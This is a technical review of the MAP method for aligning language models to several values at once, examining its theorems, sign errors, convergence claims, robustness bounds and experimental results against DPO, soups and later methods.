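Wang and colleagues describe the relation between palettes and weights as one-to-one, provided that the rewards aren't trivially constant. This condition is too weak. If a developer mistakenly loads the same helpfulness model twice, as two values each with a target of 0.6, the rewards still vary from response to response, but only the sum of the two weights affects the resulting model. In the four-response example, any two non-negative weights that add up to 0.41 give the same model.

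The weights are unique only if no weighted combination of the rewards is constant, apart from the one with all weights zero. Huang and colleagues show that the condition is stricter with many prompts, where no such combination may depend on the prompt alone. The aligned model is unique either way, so a developer with redundant rewards loses only the ability to interpret the weights.

Different palettes can also have the same weights. Theorem 4 includes the correct result that any palette at or below the base model's levels gets weights of zero. The palettes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2) therefore give the same model in the four-response example.

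The last part of Theorem 4 is a formula for how the weights change when the targets change slightly. It is printed as $d\lambda/dc=-V^{-1}$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the rewards under the aligned model, but the sign should be positive. The proof derives $d\lambda/dc=-J^{-1}$ and $J=-V$, which together give $d\lambda/dc=V^{-1}$. The positive sign is also correct because a higher target needs more weight. In the four-response example, targets of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for helpfulness alone need weights of 0, 0.41 and 0.85. Wang and colleagues suggest using the formula to check whether a small increase in a target is safe, but the printed sign would give the wrong direction for the change in weights.

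With the sign corrected, the formula is informative. In the four-response example, each value has a variance of 0.25 under the base model, and their covariance is −0.15, so

$$V^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}6.25&3.75\\3.75&6.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the helpfulness target by 0.1 while holding harmlessness steady should take weights of about 0.625 and 0.375. This is close to the 0.62 and 0.37 that MAP computes. If the two values tended to go together instead of conflicting, the off-diagonal entries would be negative, and a higher target for one would need less weight on the other. (The formula applies only while every target holds with equality and no weight has to go below zero.)

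*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses the same covariances in the other direction, from weights to changes in the values. It shows that a small step toward a weighted sum of the rewards raises a value if that value's reward has a positive covariance with the sum. Here, harmlessness starts to rise only if its weight is more than 60% of the weight on helpfulness. Because the covariances change during training, a value can improve early and get worse later.

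With many prompts, $V$ should be the average of the covariances within each prompt. Wang and colleagues define it over all responses together, which also includes variation between prompts. In the example with shares of 90% and 10%, the variance within each prompt is 0.09, but the overall variance is 0.25. The formula would therefore give just over a third of the weight needed for a small improvement.

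### Does cycling through the values reach the same model?

Theorem 5 concerns aligning a model to one value at a time, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues claim that, with enough rounds, this procedure always converges to the model that MAP would produce from all the targets at once. They argue that it converges because it is coordinate ascent on the dual, which is concave.

The proof treats the weight added at each step of the sequential procedure as interchangeable with the total weight, but the two are constrained differently. Coordinate ascent can lower a weight as long as it doesn't fall below zero. Each step of the sequential procedure starts from the current model and adds a non-negative weight, so if an earlier step added too much, no later step can reduce it.

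This made no difference in the four-response example, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and each step left the other value short of its target. It does matter when responses that satisfy one value tend to satisfy the other. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.4 to a response that is both helpful and harmless, 0.1 to one that is only helpful, 0.1 to one that is only harmless, and 0.4 to one that is neither. The targets are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness.

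| | Both | Only helpful | Only harmless | Neither | Levels | Weights | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After helpfulness | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.41, 0 | 0.020 |
| After harmlessness | 0.686 | 0.055 | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.41, 1.15 | 0.205 |
| Joint solution | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.68, 0.80 | 0, 1.39 | 0.193 |

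After two steps, both levels meet their targets, so the cycle stops. But raising harmlessness to 0.8 would alone have brought helpfulness to 0.68, so the weight on helpfulness was unnecessary. The sequential model therefore moves farther from the base model than it needs to, with a divergence of 0.205 instead of 0.193. Starting with harmlessness would have given the joint solution in one step, so the result depends on the order. The convergence claim holds when each value is at or below its target at the start of its step, so that no weight has to decrease.

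Statisticians had already addressed this problem. Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, cites Imre Csiszár's proof that plain cycling finds the distribution with the least KL divergence when the constraints are linear sets (for instance, averages that must *equal* their targets) and the number of outcomes is finite. For other convex constraints, including floors, he proposed a procedure that undoes a constraint's previous adjustment before applying the constraint again. Bhattacharya and Dykstra (1997), in *A Fenchel Duality Aspect of Iterative I-Projection Procedures*, analysed this procedure through its dual and showed that it converges to the correct solution. The equivalent fix for MAP is to recompute a value's total weight each time its turn comes. In the example, the weight on helpfulness would then drop back to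 zero in the second round.

### Errors in the reward models

Theorem 6 bounds how much small errors in the reward models can change the weights. If every score is within $\delta$ of the true one, the weights change by at most $\delta/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the rewards' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much the rewards vary in the direction in which they vary least.

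For two rewards with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in the scores could move the weights by as much as 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the same error could move them by as much as 10. Strongly conflicting rewards have the same problem, since a correlation of −0.9 also gives a $\lambda_{\min}$ of 0.1. The eigenvalue also shrinks toward zero near the edge of the feasible set, so the guarantee is weakest for ambitious palettes. A smaller eigenvalue also requires a larger pilot sample. By the paper's estimate, a $\lambda_{\min}$ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many responses for the same precision.

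The bound itself can fail, because the proof averages the true and the measured scores under the same aligned model, whereas different scores lead to different aligned models. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are harmless and score 1, the rest score 0, and the target is 0.5. The correct weight is 4.60. If the reward model gives the harmless responses 1.1 instead, the computed weight is 4.01. The difference is 0.58, and the bound allows only 0.33. (Theorem 7, which expresses the change in the weights as an integral, leaves out the same effect and has the wrong sign. If a reward model adds 0.1 to every score, a fixed target becomes easier and should need less weight, but the printed formula gives more.)

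In practice this failure is mild, since 45% of the aligned model's responses are harmless instead of 50%. A simpler guarantee covers the true average, which is what the user cares about. If the measured average meets the target and no score is off by more than $\delta$, the true average is at most $\delta$ below the target, regardless of the correlations.

Neither guarantee helps much against errors that are rare but large, because $\delta$ has to cover the largest error on any single response. Suppose half of the base model's responses are harmless and score 1, and nearly all the others score 0. One response in 1,000 is harmful, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a 10. The average error is only 0.01. With a target of 0.8, MAP computes a weight of 0.33, and the measured average is 0.8, but the true average is 0.57. The mis-scored response rises from 0.1% to 2.3% of the output, and its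 inflated score accounts for the difference between the two averages.

A pilot sample of 2,000 responses would miss this harmful response about 14% of the time. In those cases, MAP would set the weight at 1.39, and it would make the harmful response 99.8% of the output in the ideal aligned distribution. MAP-D would do much less damage, because the response would be among the sixteen candidates for only 1.6% of prompts. MAP-F has no such limit if the response comes up during training.

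Huang and colleagues prove a stability result for CAN, in which the shortfall in safety is at most proportional to the average error over the base model's responses. Because the error is averaged, one badly scored response doesn't make the bound useless. However, the constant of proportionality has to grow as alignment more strongly favours responses that the base model rarely gives, and a reward model is least likely to have been checked on those responses.

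## What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested MAP on two language models from Meta, OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama2-7B-chat (2023). Both models answered prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and OPT-1.3B also continued film reviews from IMDB. Responses had at most 50 new tokens.

Each task had six values, five of which were the same in both: helpfulness, harmlessness, diversity, coherence and perplexity. The sixth was humor for the dialogues and positiveness for the reviews. Two reward models built on GPT-2 scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and small classifiers scored humor and positiveness. The other three values measure text quality. Diversity is the share of distinct short word sequences, coherence is how close the sentences are in meaning, and perplexity is how poorly a language model predicts the text. The team used the negative logarithm of perplexity, so a higher score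 is better for all six values.

In most tests, the palette set either humor or positiveness, along with helpfulness and harmlessness, at some percentile of the base model's scores and held the text-quality measures at their starting levels.

### Does MAP reach its targets?

These are the results for OPT-1.3B on the dialogue prompts:

| Palette | Method | Humor | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Diversity | Coherence | Perplexity score |
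|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −3.34 |
| 50% | MAP-D | 2.44 | −1.38 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −3.17 |
| 60% | MAP-D | 2.48 | −1.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −3.15 |
| 70% | MAP-D | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.45 | −3.14 |
| 50% | MAP-F | 2.20 | −1.80 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.41 | −2.80 |
| 60% | MAP-F | 2.47 | −2.26 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.26 | −3.49 |
| 70% | MAP-F | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −5.04 |

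MAP-D, which chooses among sampled responses, moved the values in the right direction. With the 60% and 70% palettes it raised humor, helpfulness and harmlessness without lowering any measure of text quality, and higher targets gave higher levels. Aiming at one value was worse for the others. When MAP-D aimed only at helpfulness, harmlessness fell from 0.25 to −0.35, and when it aimed only at harmlessness, helpfulness fell from −1.47 to −1.86. (The small drop in harmlessness with the 50% palette isn't necessarily a miss, because the median score can be below the average.)

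It is harder to tell whether MAP-D reached its targets, because the paper's tables don't give the targets as numbers. The single-target tests allow a rough estimate. In the runs aimed at the 80th percentile of one value, MAP-D scored −0.75 for helpfulness and 0.97 for harmlessness. If those runs hit their targets and the scores follow a bell curve, the 70% targets are about −1.02 and 0.70. With the 70% palette, MAP-D came close to the harmlessness target (scoring 0.66) but covered only about 40% of the distance to the helpfulness target.

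For the 80% palettes, no assumption about the shape of the scores is needed. A value's target is the same number whether MAP aims at that value alone or at all of them, so the two results should be similar. The last column below gives the gain with the full palette as a share of the gain with a single target, all with MAP-D:

| Model and prompts | Value | Start | Full 80% palette | Only target | Share of gain |
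|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, dialogue | Humor | 0.60 | 2.17 | 2.21 | 98% |
| | Helpfulness | −1.01 | −0.93 | −0.39 | 13% |
| | Harmlessness | 1.25 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 65% |
| OPT-1.3B, reviews | Positiveness | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 98% |
| | Helpfulness | −1.53 | −1.06 | −0.86 | 70% |
| | Harmlessness | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 10% |

In both tests, the value with the largest weight rose almost as much as it did when aligned alone, while another value barely moved. Llama2's helpfulness was slightly lower with the 80% palette than with the 70% palette (−0.93 against −0.87), although its target was higher. These results support the claim that MAP-D can usually raise several values together, which is weaker than the "precise control of value improvement" that Wang and colleagues claim for MAP in their ICLR slides.

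One likely cause of the shortfall is the number of candidates. With sixteen candidates, MAP-D can't make any response more than sixteen times as likely as before. The weight calculation has no such limit and can put most of the probability on a few of the 2,000 pilot responses. MAP may therefore accept a palette that MAP-D can't achieve with sixteen candidates.

MAP's treatment of prompts may also contribute, because it can make the weights too small. More candidates wouldn't fix this. Wang and colleagues could estimate its effect by drawing many pilot responses per prompt and comparing the resulting weights with MAP's.

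### Why fine-tuning did worse

MAP-F, which fine-tunes the model, failed in a different way. The 70% palette's targets were more helpfulness and no loss of coherence, but fine-tuning lowered OPT-1.3B's helpfulness from −1.47 to −2.28 and its coherence from 0.43 to 0.10. Perplexity rose from about 28 to about 154.

The problem probably comes more from training than from the weights. When Wang and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on humor alone, with a weight of 16.44, humor rose only from 2.07 to 2.08, and coherence fell to 0.09. With the same weight, MAP-D reached a humor level of 2.52. In theory, increasing the weight on a single value never lowers that value's level, so the ideal model for this weight should score at least about as high on humor as MAP-D did.

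Coherence fell mainly when the weights were large. Of the thirteen fine-tuned versions of OPT-1.3B in the paper's results, seven had weights that add up to less than 4, and their coherence stayed within 0.03 of the base model's. The other six had weights that add up to more than 6, and their coherence fell by 0.06 to 0.34. The total is a crude measure, since the rewards have different scales. MAP-F leaves out the factor $\beta$, so large weights overpower the KL penalty, which could explain the loss of coherence. It doesn't explain why humor failed to rise, because a weak penalty should make it easier to raise the reward. PPO may have become unstable with rewards this large.

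Small weights didn't guarantee success either. With the 50% palette, MAP-F lowered helpfulness to −1.80, while MAP-D raised it to −1.38. On film reviews, the 70% palette raised helpfulness from −1.53 to −0.33 but lowered harmlessness from 0.58 to 0.24.

### The 80% palette and the sample responses

MAP's feasibility check rejected the 80% palette for OPT-1.3B on dialogues but accepted it for Llama2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama2's greater complexity. That may be part of the reason, but OPT-1.3B also had little room to become funnier by the classifier's measure. When humor was the sole target, its humor level rose only from 2.07 to 2.52, whereas Llama2's rose from 0.60 to 2.21. OPT-1.3B did pass the check at 80% on film reviews, where positiveness replaced humor, so the outcome depends on the values and prompts as well as the model.

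Although the 80% dialogue palette failed the check, the paper includes sample responses from an OPT-1.3B model aligned to it. Wang and colleagues don't say which weights they used. They may have first adjusted the palette so that it passed, or taken the weights from an ascent that hadn't converged.

The samples also raise doubts about the reward models. Given a prompt about how to keep track of a spouse's whereabouts, the model aligned only to harmlessness starts to give instructions for a location feature on a phone. Given a prompt about life in Hollywood, the model aligned only to helpfulness puts Hollywood on the east coast. These are single responses from a small model, so they don't show how often such responses occur. But all the results above are averages of the reward models' scores, and Wang and colleagues didn't check them against human judgments or a separate model.

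### One value at a time

With the 50%, 60% and 70% dialogue palettes, aligning OPT-1.3B to one value at a time came close to MAP's joint results after five rounds, though not after one. The comparison covers only value levels, so it doesn't settle whether the procedure reaches the same model, as claimed in Theorem 5. Two models can have similar levels and still differ in how far they have moved from the base model. The main results tables also omit KL divergence, so they don't show whether MAP meets its targets with as little change as possible.

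### Random weights, DPO and soups

To compare MAP with other methods, Wang and colleagues aligned OPT-1.3B to helpfulness and harmlessness many times and counted how often both improved. For MAP, they drew random palettes between the base model's levels and the highest scores, then computed weights for the feasible ones. For the main method they compared it with, they drew the weights directly at random. In both cases the weights added up to less than 6.

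They also trained models by DPO on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and made soups from DPO models trained on one value each. They ran both with two strengths of the KL penalty, 0.1 and 0.5. The first column of results counts models whose average reward rose on both values. The second uses win rates, which measure how often the aligned model's response scores higher than the base model's:

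| Method | Both improve, by average reward | Both improve, by win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-D | 55% | 60% |
| MAP-F | 52% | 70% |
| Random weights, decoding | 21% | 21% |
| Random weights, fine-tuning | 35% | 55% |
| DPO mixtures, 0.1 | 27% | 36% |
| DPO mixtures, 0.5 | 9% | 9% |
| DPO soups, 0.1 | 45% | 45% |
| DPO soups, 0.5 | 36% | 45% |

MAP has the highest figures, but the comparison favours it. All of its palettes set higher targets for both values, whereas random weights often put nearly all the weight on one. The DPO mixtures range from data on only one value to data on only the other, so they include models that nobody trained to improve both. Since MAP-D and the decoding version of random weights generate responses in the same way, the test compares two ways of finding weights. A developer with a pilot sample could also draw weights at random, predict the resulting levels from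 the stored scores, and discard any weights that would lower a value. Wang and colleagues didn't test this alternative, which needs little computation.

MAP also often missed its own targets. Every palette was above the starting levels, so a method that met its targets would improve both values every time. MAP-D improved both for 11 of 20 palettes. For the other nine, at least one value failed to rise above its starting level. This may be partly because the team measured the results on different prompts from the ones used to set the weights.

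The experiments also compare few models. The DPO figures are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests eleven models per row. MAP-D's lead over the better soups would then be 11 of 20 models against 5 of 11, which could easily be chance. Its lead over random weights with decoding is better supported.

The scoring is also a problem, because MAP optimizes for scores from the same reward models that measured the results. MAP-D uses these models again to choose each response from the sixteen it generates. The DPO models were trained on preference data without these scores and generate only one response. The comparison would be fairer with a separate judge and more than the two values it used. Wang and colleagues found that adding humor shrank the range of weights that improve every value, so computing the weights should help most when there are many values.

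### Criticism and later tests

In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods, including MAP, that combine several reward models and then apply reinforcement learning. They argue that this training is unstable and sensitive to the quality of the rewards, and that training a separate model for every combination of values takes too many resources. Both objections apply to MAP-F, whose results support the point about instability. MAP-D involves no training, so it avoids the instability and the need for separate models, but it still depends on the quality of the rewards.

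Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, which trains one model per value with DPO while penalising statistical dependence between the models' parameter changes. They then add these changes to the base model in many proportions and keep the mixtures that do best on validation data. On Llama2-7B, their method got higher reward scores than DPO variants and soups, and GPT-4 also preferred its responses on most values. A user with target levels could pick a mixture whose measured levels meet them, so the method competes directly with MAP, but Xu and colleagues didn't include MAP in their experiments.

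Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, also cite MAP without testing it. They describe multi-objective methods as often unstable on large models. Their method changes the activity of selected attention heads (components that pass information between words) while the model runs. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of responses that another language model judged harmless from 64% to 69%, honest from 65% to 70%, and helpful from 67% to 73%. The two comparison methods hardly changed these figures, but each received only a single step of parameter adaptation, so the results are weak evidence of what full training could do.

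No independent test or replication of MAP appears to have been published, nor any test on a newer model. Studies of related methods give some idea of what might carry over. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) used public benchmarks to compare several DPO-based methods on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A simple soup had a higher average score than ordinary DPO on all four, the same ranking as in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Some individual scores fell, however. With Qwen2.5-7B, the soup scored 34.9% on a test of following instructions, below the original model's 39.7%.

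The choice of model seems to matter a great deal for fine-tuning. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* trained models to solve math problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine existing methods of combining rewards. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same training procedure, most methods improved all three values, but a fixed weighted sum, which MAP-F also trains on, still lost accuracy. MAP-F might do better because it derives its weights from target levels, which this experiment didn't do, but a better base model alone may not solve MAP-F's problems.

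*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to the kind of evaluation that MAP lacks. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one value subject to floors on the others and recomputes the weights for each word it generates. With helpfulness as the main value and a floor on harmlessness, GPT-4 rated its responses as at least as helpful 22.3 percentage points more often than those of a leading method based on weights. To check what a floor means in practice, the researchers scored responses from Zephyr-7B for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The same check would let a MAP user choose a target by the share of responses likely to be harmless, instead of by a percentile of the base model's scores.
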